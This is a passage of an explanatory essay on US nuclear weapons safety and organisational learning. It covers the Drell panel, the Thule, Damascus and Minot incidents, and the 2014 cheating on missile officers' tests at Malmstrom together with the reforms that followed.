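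The Pentagon and the civilian agency, now the Department of Energy, disagreed about what counted as proof. A Pentagon official insisted that any safety study of the missile had to estimate probabilities. Energy officials replied that this was impossible because nobody could predict how the hardware would behave in a fire. Under the Pentagon's rule, a weapon could have stayed on alert because it was too poorly understood to analyse. The Drell panel took the opposite view, that those who wanted to deploy a weapon should have to prove it was safe.

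Luck was part of the reason the Pentagon finally acted. Senator John Glenn heard Peurifoy's briefing during a campaign trip to New Mexico in April 1989 and promised to raise it with the energy secretary. Gordon Moe, a consultant who had led an official safety review the year before, then briefed the energy and defense secretaries. In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert. Within weeks Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off alert. In July a joint study provided the probabilities the Pentagon had asked for and confirmed that the missile's safety was inadequate. Cheney made the ban permanent in December.

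Officials had fixed another problem much faster. In 1988 they discovered a fault in the W79, a nuclear artillery shell. The Los Angeles Times (1990) called this fault the most politically sensitive of the safety lapses, and the Drell panel praised the rapid modification of such shells. The government could evidently act quickly when a fault was new and embarrassing, but the SRAM-A's faults had been known for so long that leaving it on alert had become normal.

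### The Drell panel and after

The Drell panel reported in December 1990. New three-dimensional computer calculations had shown that accidental nuclear detonation was a greater risk for some warheads than designers had believed. The panel wanted strong and weak links in every weapon, and insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits in every bomb or missile that aircraft carried. It also asked for a review of whether to redesign the Trident II.

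Several of the panel's proposals concerned who could press safety concerns. It wanted "Red Teams", independent of the designers, to look for dangers in each weapon and take unresolved disagreements directly to the two secretaries. Laboratory directors would have the same access in exceptional cases. The panel also objected to a law that reserved a key safety post in the Energy Department for a serving general or admiral. The holder, then a one-star admiral, chaired a safety committee that included two-star officers, and the panel thought doing the job properly could threaten his career.

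In 1991 the two secretaries issued a joint policy that called safety, security, control and effectiveness all "of paramount importance". By the mid-1990s the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament, judged that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, largely because the government had retired the older weapons. With the Cold War over, the services lost much less by giving up an unsafe bomb. The panel's arguments probably helped, but Peurifoy had been making much the same ones since 1974.

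The weapons the services still wanted changed more slowly. The Navy deployed the W88 with conventional explosive. In 2005 Sandia National Laboratories was still preparing to put a different warhead, the W87, on the Minuteman III to give that missile the safety features the panel had outlined.

Not all the new arrangements for raising concerns were secure either. In 1994 officials merged the council's safety committee into a general one, although one of the safety committee's original members, from the Energy Department, objected in writing. Sandia's director did gain a formal duty to write to the two secretaries every year about the state of the stockpile. In 1999 Sandia told the Senate that the director's letter that year had affirmed that the weapons were safe. In the same statement, Sandia warned that receiving less money than requested would jeopardise its work.

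## What did nuclear organisations learn from accidents?

Scott Sagan, who had warned about backup safeguards, also argued that nuclear organisations learn much less from accidents than outsiders expect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* counts 25 nuclear weapons accidents involving Air Force aircraft between February 1950 and January 1968. These accidents should have been more persuasive than the burned circuit boards and safety studies that Sandia's engineers used to try to persuade officials for sixteen years.

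### Why Sagan expected little learning

Sagan made this argument in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. His short summary, *Limits of safety*, attributes the problem to "parochial interests", meaning that people protect their own unit, service and career as well as pursuing the organisation's official goals. An honest investigation can threaten all of those interests.

The evidence from a near miss is also ambiguous. If three safeguards fail and the fourth holds, one officer may conclude that the system nearly failed and another that it worked, and both have the facts right. Secrecy makes it harder to learn from near misses, because a unit that has had one may not be allowed to tell another unit with the same equipment. The people who know most about what went wrong are often the ones an honest report would hurt.

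As an invented example, suppose a sound procedure leads to one near miss every ten years and a faulty one leads to one every year. If all units report everything, headquarters can tell the two procedures apart within a few years. But if units with the faulty procedure report only one near miss in ten, because they have more to hide, headquarters gets one report a decade for either procedure.

Sagan examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the early-warning system and a bomber crash in Greenland in 1968. According to *Book Reviews The Limits of Safety*, he then used later events, such as the nuclear alert of 1973, to check whether the military had corrected its earlier mistakes. Bruce Blair, a former missileer, called the book by far the most careful study of nuclear weapons safety ever written, though Princeton University Press selected this praise to promote the book. Sagan worked from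 formerly secret archives, so he mostly found what someone had written down and probably underestimated concealment. But he was also looking for alarming events, and may have made them seem more typical than they were.

### Improvised launches and false warnings in 1962

In October 1962 the Air Force was still installing its first Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and Boeing's technicians had not finished testing them. *Appendix 3.4 Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (2016) describes a plan from that period for Boeing and other contractors to do the maintenance that Strategic Air Command could not yet do itself. When the Cuban crisis began, General Thomas Power ordered the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch the missiles anyway. According to the base's *Missile crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, Andrus's airmen had to "kluge the system", or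 improvise a workaround. They put the first missile on alert on the afternoon of 27 October, the day before Nikita Khrushchev ordered the Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

A Minuteman launch was supposed to require crews in two launch centres. By Sagan's account, the workaround let officers at Malmstrom launch missiles on their own, in serious breach of the safety rules. When the Air Force investigated after the crisis, someone altered the evidence so that higher authorities would not find out.

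The base's own account treats the episode as a success and quotes Andrus's belief that "the weapon system had not yet been invented that professional Airmen could not outsmart". That is reassuring to someone worried that missiles might not launch when ordered, but not to someone worried that people could get round the controls. If Sagan is right about the altered evidence, nobody above the wing could punish anyone or learn from what happened. The workaround became unnecessary once more launch centres were ready. But Power's order had made Andrus choose between disobeying his general and bending the safety rules, and a future commander could face the same choice.

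Sagan describes a different kind of early-warning failure on 28 October, when radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack was running when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. The office that normally told them about passing satellites had been doing other work during the crisis. The air defence command learned that the warning was false when the predicted impact time passed without an explosion.

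One could take the 1962 false alarm as evidence that the system worked, because officers waited and nobody retaliated, or as a reason not to run simulated attacks on live warning equipment. In November 1979 a training tape again put a false Soviet attack on NORAD's screens, this time a massive one. NORAD then built a separate site for testing. The 1979 alarm may have led to a lasting fix because it soon reached the newspapers and Congress, while the 1962 one had stayed secret.

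Some risks caused no accident, so there was nothing to report or investigate. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells Sagan's story of an Atlas missile that was ready for a test launch at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California when the alert began. The base fitted nuclear warheads to its other missiles and then launched the test missile on schedule. Soviet observers might have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack, but they did not.

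### The bomber at Thule

On 21 January 1968 a B-52 carrying seven men and four hydrogen bombs was circling near Thule Air Base in Greenland. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) explains that the bomber was there to watch the base's early-warning radar. If the base went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether the cause was a technical fault or a Soviet attack.

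Major Alfred D'Amario had put foam cushions near a heating outlet under a seat. About six hours into the flight the crew turned up the heat, and the cushions caught fire. Six men ejected and survived, but the co-pilot, Leonard Svitenko, died. The bomber hit the sea ice seven and a half miles from the base. According to MiGFlug's *Thule 1968*, the conventional explosive in all four bombs went off but produced no nuclear yield.

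Most accounts of the accident blame the cushions and look no further. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a European guide to accident investigation, lists stopping at the direct cause as a symptom of failure to learn. An investigator who stops there will recommend a rule about cushions. Sagan went further and asked what would have happened if the bomber had hit the base. Headquarters would have lost contact with the radar, along with the aircraft it relied on to find out why, and might have thought a Soviet attack had begun.

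The day after the crash, Strategic Air Command ordered nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft. Bombers still monitored Thule in 1969, but without nuclear bombs. The order removed much of the danger Sagan described, whether or not the officers who gave it had that danger in mind. It is the best example of learning among his cases.

The command could have learned the same lesson from the Goldsboro crash in 1961 or the Palomares collision in 1966. By 1968, it had much less to lose by stopping the flights. It had a large force of missiles in silos, the Navy had missiles at sea, and General Power, who had designed the airborne alert, had retired. The 1968 crash in Greenland also embarrassed Denmark, which governed the island and officially did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory. Stopping the flights was the right decision, but by then it also suited the command's interests, so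 it is only weak evidence against Sagan's argument.

### The socket at Damascus

The Titan II was a liquid-fuelled missile, much larger than the Minuteman, with a warhead of about nine megatons. On the evening of 18 September 1980, airmen were servicing one in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas. Hartsell (2006), in *Titan missile crisis*, says the accident happened at the end of a 16-hour day. According to Arkansas Online's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015), the men had forgotten the correct wrench and used an unauthorised one that had been used as a doorstop. A socket weighing almost nine pounds fell off the wrench, rolled off the work platform, bounced and punctured a fuel tank.

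The missile leaked for about eight and a half hours. The launch crew left the control centre, so nobody could read the pressures in the tanks. About 1,400 people evacuated the surrounding area. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser's 2013 book *Command and Control*, the wing at Little Rock referred its decisions to Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska, and nobody at the silo was to act without approval. A review of the book on the website Fourmilab criticises the Air Force because it "could not come to a decision" as the situation got worse. The generals had reason to be cautious, because no Titan II had ever exploded in a closed silo and nobody knew what would happen. But waiting was also risky, because the pressures were changing while they deliberated.

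That night Sergeant Jeff Kennedy, a maintenance technician, went back into the complex without permission to read the tank pressures. His commanders later sent him back in with Senior Airman David Livingston to investigate the leak. The two men were leaving at about 3 a.m. when the fuel vapour exploded. The blast threw the 750-ton silo door a quarter of a mile, and the warhead landed near the gate without detonating. Livingston died of his injuries, and 21 others were hurt.

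The Air Force reprimanded Kennedy, apparently for his earlier entry. In May 1981 it also awarded medals for heroism to Kennedy, four other survivors and, posthumously, Livingston, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*. Both decisions had some justification, since commanders need to know who is inside a silo that may explode, and Kennedy had been brave. But the reprimand showed other technicians that they could get into trouble for collecting information their commanders needed.

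There had been many warnings. The Broken Arrow Project's *September 19, 1980* reports that the Air Force disclosed 125 accidents at Titan sites between 1975 and 1979, or more than two a month. In August 1978 a leak of oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, killed two airmen and injured thirty others at Rock, Kansas. The Arkansas sites had ten more leaks and accidents between March 1979 and September 1980.

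Afterwards, investigators recommended better communication with local officials and a change to the policy of neither confirming nor denying that a weapon was present at an accident site. These recommendations were useful, but they dealt with the response to an accident. The Air Force removed the hazard by retiring the last Titan II in 1987.

Forty years after the explosion, *AMC Heritage* (2020), an article in the Air Force safety magazine The Mobility Forum, urged readers to think of Damascus whenever they reach for a tool. It also reported that the airman who dropped the socket still replays the night every day. The advice is sensible, but someone will eventually drop a heavy tool in a silo no matter how often the Air Force repeats it. A barrier below the work platform would have protected the missile whether or not the airmen were careful.

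### Six warheads nobody missed

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and its pilots did not know that it had six nuclear warheads under one wing. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles between the two bases and was supposed to remove the warheads first. The bomber carried six missiles under each wing, on a mount called a pylon.

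According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the mix-up began when staff at Minot swapped one of the planned pylons for another whose missiles had parts closer to expiry. They changed the movement plan, but the documents that crews used for daily work still listed the original pylon, from which nobody had removed the warheads.

Several people could still have caught the mistake. The table combines the board's report with the list that Senator Carl Levin read out at a hearing on the flight, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

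| Who | What they should have done | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage building | Check every weapon inside before any other work began | Did not check properly |
| Deputy maintenance chief | Report that the pylon's number was wrong and ask for a check | Noticed the number but did neither |
| Tow crew | Check what the missiles contained | Did not check |
| Munitions scheduling office | Confirm the pylon's status before letting it move | Gave permission without confirming |
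| Crew chief at the aircraft | Check the missiles before accepting them | Accepted them unchecked |
| Flight crew | Check all the missiles and record it in the log | Did neither |

A crew at Barksdale found the warheads when it followed the procedure after unloading the missiles. The warheads had been out of place for more than 36 hours by then, and nobody had noticed. Major General Douglas Raaberg, who led the first investigation, told the senators that about 25 people had failed to do something they were required to do.

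For so many people to skip a check on the same day, skipping it must have become normal. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews habitually hooked up the tow vehicle before it was finished. Minot had once used placards and orange cones to mark pylons without warheads, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signature each time a bomber weapon changed hands, though it still required one for missile warheads. Some other crews the board interviewed did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant they had to look at it. Everyone also believed the missiles were empty, which weakened all the later checks.

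Minot usually did well in inspections. But units could learn the date up to 18 months ahead and put forward their best people, and the readiness test sometimes required them to prepare only one aircraft. LeMay's inspectors, who arrived without warning, would have had a better chance of seeing how crews normally worked.

The official reviews disagreed about how far the problem went. The first investigation blamed failures of leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen at the two bases. A second Air Force review found that the service's policies were sound but that it was paying less attention to nuclear work, while the Defense Science Board found that attention had declined throughout the Pentagon. Senator John Warner pointed out that it was hard to reconcile calling the incident isolated with describing a long decline in discipline. The board's explanation seems better, because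 crews who had nothing to do with the flight were also confused about the rules.

The Air Force temporarily took 90 people off nuclear duties, although it later found that some had not been involved. It removed seven leaders from their posts, including a wing commander and two group commanders, and took action against 13 people under military law. It counted all its nuclear weapons and found none missing.

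That count checked for a repeat of the Air Force's last mistake and did not reveal an older one, the shipment of secret missile parts to Taiwan. Taiwan had ordered helicopter batteries in 2006 but received fuses for Minuteman warheads. The fuses contained no nuclear material, so a count of weapons would not have included them. American officials discovered the mistake only in March 2008. The secretary of the Air Force, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General T. Michael Moseley, resigned in June 2008 over these and other incidents, according to The Black Vault, an archive of government documents.

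### How nuclear work lost its standing

Most of the habits that led to the Minot flight developed after the Cold War. Bombers came off alert in September 1991, and the Air Force dissolved Strategic Air Command in June 1992. The bombers, missiles and tankers eventually went to three different commands, none of which had nuclear war as its main mission. The command that took over the bombers stopped nuclear readiness inspections for about three years.

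The Defense Science Board measured the decline by the rank of the most senior person who worked on nuclear forces every day. In 1990 that was the four-star general who ran Strategic Air Command. In 2007, at its successor, US Strategic Command, it was a lieutenant colonel or Navy commander in a job meant for someone a rank higher. At Air Force headquarters, the rank had fallen from two-star general to colonel. A sergeant worried about missing placards in 2007 had fewer senior officers to tell than one in 1990.

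Ambitious officers could see that the Air Force valued conventional work more than nuclear work. B-52 crews told the board that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. New crews flew no nuclear training flights on their first course, and their instructors were not qualified for nuclear work. A new crew could spend 120 days in Guam on conventional duties before qualifying. One experienced pilot told the board: "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results." A panel had warned in 1998 that people in both the Air Force and the Navy no longer saw nuclear work as a promising career. People put their effort into the work that earned rewards, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two tasks predicts.

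The shift was understandable, because the Air Force had been fighting conventional wars almost continuously since 1991. The board accepted that there were good reasons for most of the changes, but nobody seems to have considered their combined effect.

The Navy kept the office that managed its submarine missiles largely unchanged from 1957, with an admiral in charge, and the board found little loss of attention there. The Air Force's missile wings also did only nuclear work and kept their signed handovers. This suggests that the organisation of nuclear work mattered as much as the end of the Cold War. But a handful of cases can't prove it, and the Taiwan shipment counts against it because it involved missile parts.

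Critics thought the reviewers had an interest of their own. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, led by the former defense secretary James Schlesinger, studied the Minot and Taiwan incidents in 2008. Its instructions were to examine how the Pentagon controlled nuclear weapons and to strengthen international understanding of the American deterrent's role and credibility. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* objected that the task force went too far with the second aim and wrote as an advocate for nuclear weapons. The Defense Science Board's panel also included several retired generals and admirals, who were likely to think nuclear work deserved more respect.

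This criticism applies Sagan's point about interests to the investigators. It weakens the claim that national leaders needed to praise nuclear deterrence more often, because a tow crew can check a missile without believing in deterrence. It doesn't affect the findings about missing signatures and skipped checks, which people could have confirmed whatever their view of nuclear weapons.

### Which repairs lasted

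*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (2016) reprints Sagan's verdict that nuclear organisations had "less success than we knew" but more than anyone should reasonably have expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that usually only one or two things had gone wrong in past incidents, so many posed little danger in themselves. But it also found that such failures were frequent, and each one left fewer safeguards working.

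Some of the changes made after accidents worked very well. Once the airborne alert ended, bombers no longer routinely flew with live hydrogen bombs. When Levin asked whether the Minot missiles could have scattered plutonium if the crew had dropped them, the Air Force replied that this was highly unlikely, partly because the warheads contained insensitive explosive. The safer design therefore protected people from a handling mistake that its designers had probably not foreseen.

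The response to Minot worked too, at least for a time. In October 2008, the Air Force announced a new command for bombers and missiles. The Defense Science Board found in 2013 that the nuclear forces had returned to high standards of discipline, in the same report that criticised the Personnel Reliability Program. But General Welch had told the senators in 2008 that the corrections made after earlier problems "didn't endure". His Independent Review for the Department of Defense found in 2014 that attention had soon faded again.

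The safety fixes that lasted best did not depend on people staying attentive. If bombers don't carry hydrogen bombs in flight, even a careless crew can't crash with one. A signed handover or a 45-minute check works only as long as people keep doing it, and they are most likely to stop after a long period without accidents. Organisations can't design away every hazard, so they still need such checks, and they need someone to monitor regularly whether people carry them out on ordinary days.

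To remove a hazard, an organisation usually has to give up something it wants, whereas it gives up very little by blaming an airman. The Air Force had strong reasons to keep its Titans on alert in 1980, so it is not surprising that it punished airmen before it retired the missiles. Organisations were more likely to fix problems when outsiders were involved. Denmark's objections mattered after Thule, and the people who found the Minot warheads worked at a different base and had nothing to hide. At Malmstrom, by contrast, the wing that broke the rules also controlled much of the evidence.

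Many industries now try to separate learning from punishment, an approach safety specialists call a just culture. Braun (2026), in *Psychology of Failure*, describes it as asking what went wrong instead of who caused the problem. This doesn't rule out discipline. A crew that deliberately skips a check on a nuclear weapon is more to blame than a technician who drops a socket, and a commander who has let everyone skip it for years is arguably more to blame than the crew. The Air Force was right to look beyond the airmen at Minot. But i2Insights' *Accountability and adapting to surprises* warns that if people see accountability as illegitimate or not based on how the work is really done, they become defensive and stop reporting.

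The case of the deputy maintenance chief at Minot, who noticed the wrong number on the pylon, shows why this is difficult. He could have stopped the flight, and he deserved criticism for saying nothing. But investigators knew about his lapse only because it came out that he had noticed the number. Punishing him more heavily than the people who never looked would give the next person in his position the same reason to keep quiet that LeMay's bomber crews had.

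## Why did missile officers cheat on their tests?

After the Minot flight in 2007, the Air Force inspected its nuclear units more often and more strictly. The inspectors did not notice that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were texting each other the answers to their monthly tests, apparently from November 2011 to November 2013. The officers wanted perfect scores. Lowther (2015), in *A year later*, writes that none of them cheated in order to pass. He served on the team that investigated them, so he is not an independent witness, but the general in charge of the missile force said the same.

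### What a perfect score was worth

Missileers took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90 percent, so an officer could get three questions wrong and still pass. But Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James told reporters that officers felt driven to score 100 percent every time, and that in some cases promotions had depended on test scores alone (Defense Department, 2014).

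Commanders had little besides test scores to compare missile officers by. When an alert shift goes well, the crew works through its checklists and nothing happens. Fujii-Takamoto (2016), in *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force*, explains that supervisors could tell officers apart only when one of them made a mistake. Monthly tests gave supervisors a score for every officer, although crews thought the tests had little to do with how well they did the job.

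Suppose, for illustration, that an excellent officer has a 98 percent chance of knowing the answer to any question. She will pass 99.7 percent of her tests, but her chance of a perfect score on a 30-question test is about 55 percent (0.98³⁰), and her chance of three perfect scores in a month is only about 16 percent. Copying would barely improve her chance of passing, but it would give her a perfect record. If half her squadron is copying, her honest scores will also make her look worse than colleagues who know less.

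Missileers tried to excel partly so that they could spend less time underground. High scores helped an officer become an instructor, and the Independent Review found that this move cut an officer's alerts from eight a month to two.

Air Force pilots advance by flying more. A B-52 co-pilot needs 600 flying hours and at least 60 flights in the bomber to become an aircraft commander. An aircraft commander needs 1,200 hours, including 500 in command of a B-52, to become an instructor. Flying hours are also much harder to fake than test answers. The missile force, by contrast, moved its most capable officers out of the launch centres and into classrooms and offices.

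Most missileers could not stay in the missile force after their first assignment because it had too few jobs for them. They also believed, with considerable evidence, that officers who spent the least time on alert had the best chance of staying. From the early 1990s until 2013, the Air Force combined missile and space careers, and ambitious officers heard that "if you're not in space, you're not in the race". None of the 15 trainees in a focus group wanted to be a missileer, according to Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

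### What the investigators counted

The Air Force discovered the cheating by chance. Its Office of Special Investigations was looking into drug use by two young officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Their phones held messages to or from 11 officers at six other bases, including two officers at Malmstrom. When the investigators searched missileers' phones at Malmstrom, they found test material. One message included a photograph of a classified answer.

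Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson led Air Force Global Strike Command, which the Air Force had created for its bombers and missiles after the Minot flight. He asked Lieutenant General Mike Holmes, from the Air Force's training command, to investigate the cheating and the culture behind it. News reports gave different totals because the inquiry kept growing and two sets of investigators divided the cases.

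| Officers | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| 34 | Suspects when the Air Force announced the cheating in mid-January 2014 |
| 92 | Officers under investigation at a briefing later that month |
| 98 | Officers with cases by the time of Holmes's inquiry |
| 88 | Cases that Holmes reviewed, after the criminal investigators kept 10 |
| 79 | Cases out of the 88 in which Holmes found misconduct |
| 100 | Everyone who had come under investigation by 27 March |
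| 91 | The 100 minus the nine officers whom Holmes cleared |

Wilson also gave 91 as the number of cases that commanders were handling, while the criminal investigators still had nine. Fujii-Takamoto gives a total of 89, apparently by adding the 10 criminal cases to the 79. Malmstrom had roughly 200 missileers, so about half of them came under investigation.

Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* divides the 79 officers by what they did. Twenty-eight both sent and received answers, and four only sent them. Nine asked for answers and got them, 30 received them, and three asked but got nothing. The other five knew and kept quiet. Because 32 officers sent answers, the cheating looks more like colleagues doing each other favours than a few people seeking an advantage.

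The Personnel Reliability Program also required each of the 79 to report what the others were doing. That requirement failed for about two years at a base where missileers depended on each other to notice wrongdoing. James said the outcome could have been very different if one person had spoken up. But a lieutenant who reported the cheating would have had to accuse a large share of his colleagues, including some who had only tried to help him.

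### Bad officers or a bad system

Wilson attributed most of the trouble to four officers at the centre of the network, three of whom were also under investigation over drugs. He said the cheating would probably never have happened without those officers. Phones had also made it easy to send answers to many people at once.

Four people may explain how the answers spread, but the tests and the guidance officers received help explain why so many others wanted them. Members of a launch crew correct each other's mistakes, whereas the classroom tests measured each officer alone. The tests made no allowance for experience, so crew commanders felt pressure to help their deputies. Holmes's investigators found that leaders had never clearly explained when help became cheating. Some trainees had learned from instructors at Vandenberg Air Force Base to expect help with tests at their first posting.

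Senior officers set a confusing example. They took each test together before the crews did, to check that it was fair, and some crews assumed the officers were helping one another. One missileer told the investigators, "Our squadron leadership was just another generation of cheaters." In the investigators' survey, 60.2 percent of respondents agreed to some extent that squadron leaders knew about improper behaviour, and another 10.4 percent declined to answer.

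The investigators nevertheless concluded that no commander had taken part in this cheating or known about it. The two findings are compatible, because "improper behaviour" covers much more than texting answers. Young officers in trouble also had a reason to blame their superiors. Still, three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, and Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, told the Associated Press that they had more likely adopted existing standards when they arrived. His explanation fits the Vandenberg evidence better than the idea that four people corrupted a healthy wing.

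The Air Force found no cheating at its other two missile bases, but it didn't look as hard there. In January, Air Force Global Strike Command publicly promised that every crew member at those bases would be asked about sharing test material. Wilson later said he had asked every missileer whether they knew of any compromised test. When reporters asked whether Holmes had asked individuals at the other bases if they had cheated, Wilson said only that Holmes had asked focus groups specific questions. He also didn't describe any search of phones at those bases, since no evidence had led there.

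The silence at the other bases is weak evidence that no one cheated there, because anyone who admitted knowing about cheating could have lost the right to work with nuclear weapons. The officers at Malmstrom had also said nothing until investigators read their phones. The survey found similar attitudes to testing at all three bases, although officers at Malmstrom had significantly less confidence that the tests were fair and honest. The survey was taken after the scandal broke, which may account for some of the difference.

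Officers still had a choice about whether to cheat. About half the missileers at Malmstrom faced the same pressure for perfect scores and never came under investigation. The Independent Review also stated that the conditions did not justify cheating. But punishing the officers who cheated would not have relieved the pressure on the next group of lieutenants if their careers still depended on the same scores.

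### Whom the Air Force punished

On 27 March 2014 the Air Force removed nine leaders at Malmstrom, including the colonel in charge of missile operations, his deputy, the commanders of all three missile squadrons and the commander of the squadron that trained the crews. The wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned and retired, but nobody above the wing lost their job over the cheating.

By early 2015, 16 of the officers who cheated had lost pay and received reprimands, and most of the rest had received milder written penalties. Four cases were still open.

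Wilson said the nine leaders had failed to supervise their crews, but he also said commanders across the missile force supervised too much. Officers in launch centres were calling their squadron or group commanders for permission on decisions that a lieutenant or captain should have made. A reporter asked which of the two failings the leaders were losing their jobs for. Wilson replied that a commander can know what is happening in a squadron without directing everyone in it.

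That distinction is reasonable but may be hard to act on. A new squadron commander could see that nine officers had lost their posts for missing something and that nobody had lost one for checking too much. The safest response for his career would have been to check more, which is how the missile force had reacted to its earlier failures.

### How the demand for perfection raised risk

The Independent Review attributed the cheating to a much wider problem, which it summarised as "micro-perfection generates macro-risk". Nuclear forces need very high standards for the tasks that matter most, but leaders demanded zero mistakes in paperwork as well as in operations. The review found that they often did so to protect themselves from criticism. After each incident, headquarters added new steps to prevent another. Eventually no wing commander could follow every instruction that applied to his unit,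 and the extra work took time from tasks that did affect safety.

Wilson pointed out that the missile system relies on backup equipment, standard procedures and teamwork, so that one person's error does little harm. Fear of failure weakened this protection because officers stopped identifying their own weak points. Holmes's investigators found that crews considered it counterproductive to point out their own errors. Copying answers also weakened the protection, because a commander whose officers all score 100 percent cannot tell which procedures they have misunderstood.

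Inspections had become an aim in themselves. Some units described their daily work to the reviewers in terms of what inspectors would look at. In 2013 the missile wing at Minot went through 32 inspections and similar exercises, including its own rehearsals. These covered more than 100 days and took up 293 working days of its commanders' time. The wing also received 59 other groups of visitors. A single inspection team could have 90 members, and one person's mistake could cause the entire wing to fail.

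Inspections understandably became more frequent and stricter after the Minot flight. Many current and former officers told Lowther that the stricter inspections, without more staff or money, had helped to cause the cheating. Officers at Malmstrom were still trading test answers when the Defense Science Board praised the nuclear forces' discipline in 2013. Strict inspections can apparently restore discipline in the work that inspectors watch while making people less honest elsewhere.

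The review also described a gap between what leaders said and what they did. Leaders called the nuclear mission uniquely important, but missileers drove for up to three hours to reach their launch centres, often in vehicles with more than 200,000 miles on them. Equipment stayed broken for months or years. One unit looked almost fully staffed on paper, but it had only 40 percent of the experienced technicians it needed and 140 percent of the apprentices. Crews kept the missiles on alert anyway, so senior leaders could assume that all was well.

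Lowther blames much of this on neglect after the Cold War. Neglect helps explain why officers wanted to get away from alert duty, but it explains the demand for perfection less well, because that was already the rule when LeMay ran Strategic Air Command. Richard Brown, a launch officer from 1973 to 1977, commented under Lowther's article that crews in his day called it "Management By Fear". One reader's memory is weak evidence, but it fits the older history. The Air Force kept Strategic Air Command's intolerance of mistakes after it stopped giving missile crews the money and standing that the command had given them.

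### The Navy's reactor exam

At about the same time, the Navy discovered cheating at its training site in Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors learn to run the reactors that power submarines and aircraft carriers. The exam was part of an advanced qualification for supervising work on a reactor. Sailors in the nuclear force could not become chief petty officers without it, and many took jobs at Charleston largely to get it. They moved their families there, and some bought houses. They worked 12-hour days and studied in the evening.

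The Independent Review found the two cases remarkably alike, even though these sailors ran reactors rather than weapons. In both places, a test meant to check whether someone could do a job had come to decide their career. People also doubted that the tests measured anything useful. On Navy exams, sailors had to recite procedures that they should always read from a checklist when running a reactor. Sailors said that if they studied more and too many of them passed, outside inspectors would call the exam too easy, so the examiners made it harder and more obscure.

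Unlike the Air Force with its missiles, the Navy had not passed its reactor programme from one command to another. A four-star admiral oversaw the training, but people at Charleston still cheated. This suggests that the career value of the test did more to cause the cheating at Malmstrom than the low standing of missile work did, though two cases are too few to be sure.

The services also investigated differently. Holmes examined both the accused officers and the pressures on missileers. The Navy's formal investigation established what the accused sailors had done but did not examine whether the organisation had contributed. The review called on the Navy to study those wider causes, especially because there had been cheating elsewhere in the fleet. The head of the reactor programme had already begun that work.

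### Changing the tests and the job

Soon after Holmes reported, the Air Force made the monthly tests pass-fail. It kept the pass mark at 90 percent but stopped recording scores. For the officer who knows 98 percent of the answers, copying had raised her chance of a perfect score from 55 percent to 100 percent. Now she needed only to pass, and copying raised her chance of that from 99.7 percent to 100 percent, which is hardly worth the risk of getting caught. The same change would probably have done much less at Charleston, where careers depended on passing.

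Pass-fail marking also left commanders without their easiest way to compare officers. If they had replaced test scores with simulator scores, officers would have faced the same pressure in the simulator, where sessions had already turned from practice into tests. Wilson planned to copy the system for aircrews, in which evaluators test each person over a 17-month cycle. A missileer would take an open-book and a closed-book written test, deal with emergencies in the simulator, and then work a real alert while an evaluator watched. Nobody can practise launching a real missile, but an evaluator can see how a crew handles faults and makes decisions on an ordinary shift.

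By early 2015 the missile wings had replaced the monthly tests with an extra simulator session. Crews could practise what they were bad at without losing their certification for a mistake. The Air Force also began moving instructors back into the missile squadrons and making crew commanders responsible for training their deputies.

A new career plan addressed officers' wish to escape alert duty. Officers would spend three years on alert and then three as instructors or evaluators. The later job still meant fewer alerts, but officers would reach it through experience rather than by outscoring their friends. The plan also meant that instructors would have spent longer doing the work they taught. The Independent Review had proposed similar experience requirements. It had also proposed that officers leaving the missile force name three possible careers and be guaranteed one of them. Fewer than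 100 officers a year needed such a choice, so the promise would have been easy for the Air Force to keep.

The review suggested special pay for people who regularly worked in the missile fields, and badges for long service on alert. The old promotions had gone to people who outscored their colleagues. The new rewards would depend on doing the job, so they would give nobody a new reason to cheat.

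Many practical improvements came from the Force Improvement Program, in which junior airmen interviewed 835 of their peers and surveyed about 1,800 more. This was probably a better way to hear about problems than another inspection, because the airmen asking the questions could not fail anyone. The Air Force shifted $160 million to the missile force, bought 95 trucks and had its launch centres deep-cleaned. Global Strike Command also received funding for 1,102 more posts.

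The review's preferred leadership change was to put a four-star general in charge of Global Strike Command, as in other major Air Force commands. General Robin Rand became its first four-star commander in 2015. A fourth star can help a commander win arguments about money and staff, but the Charleston case shows that cheating can still happen under a four-star leader.

### Whether the reforms lasted

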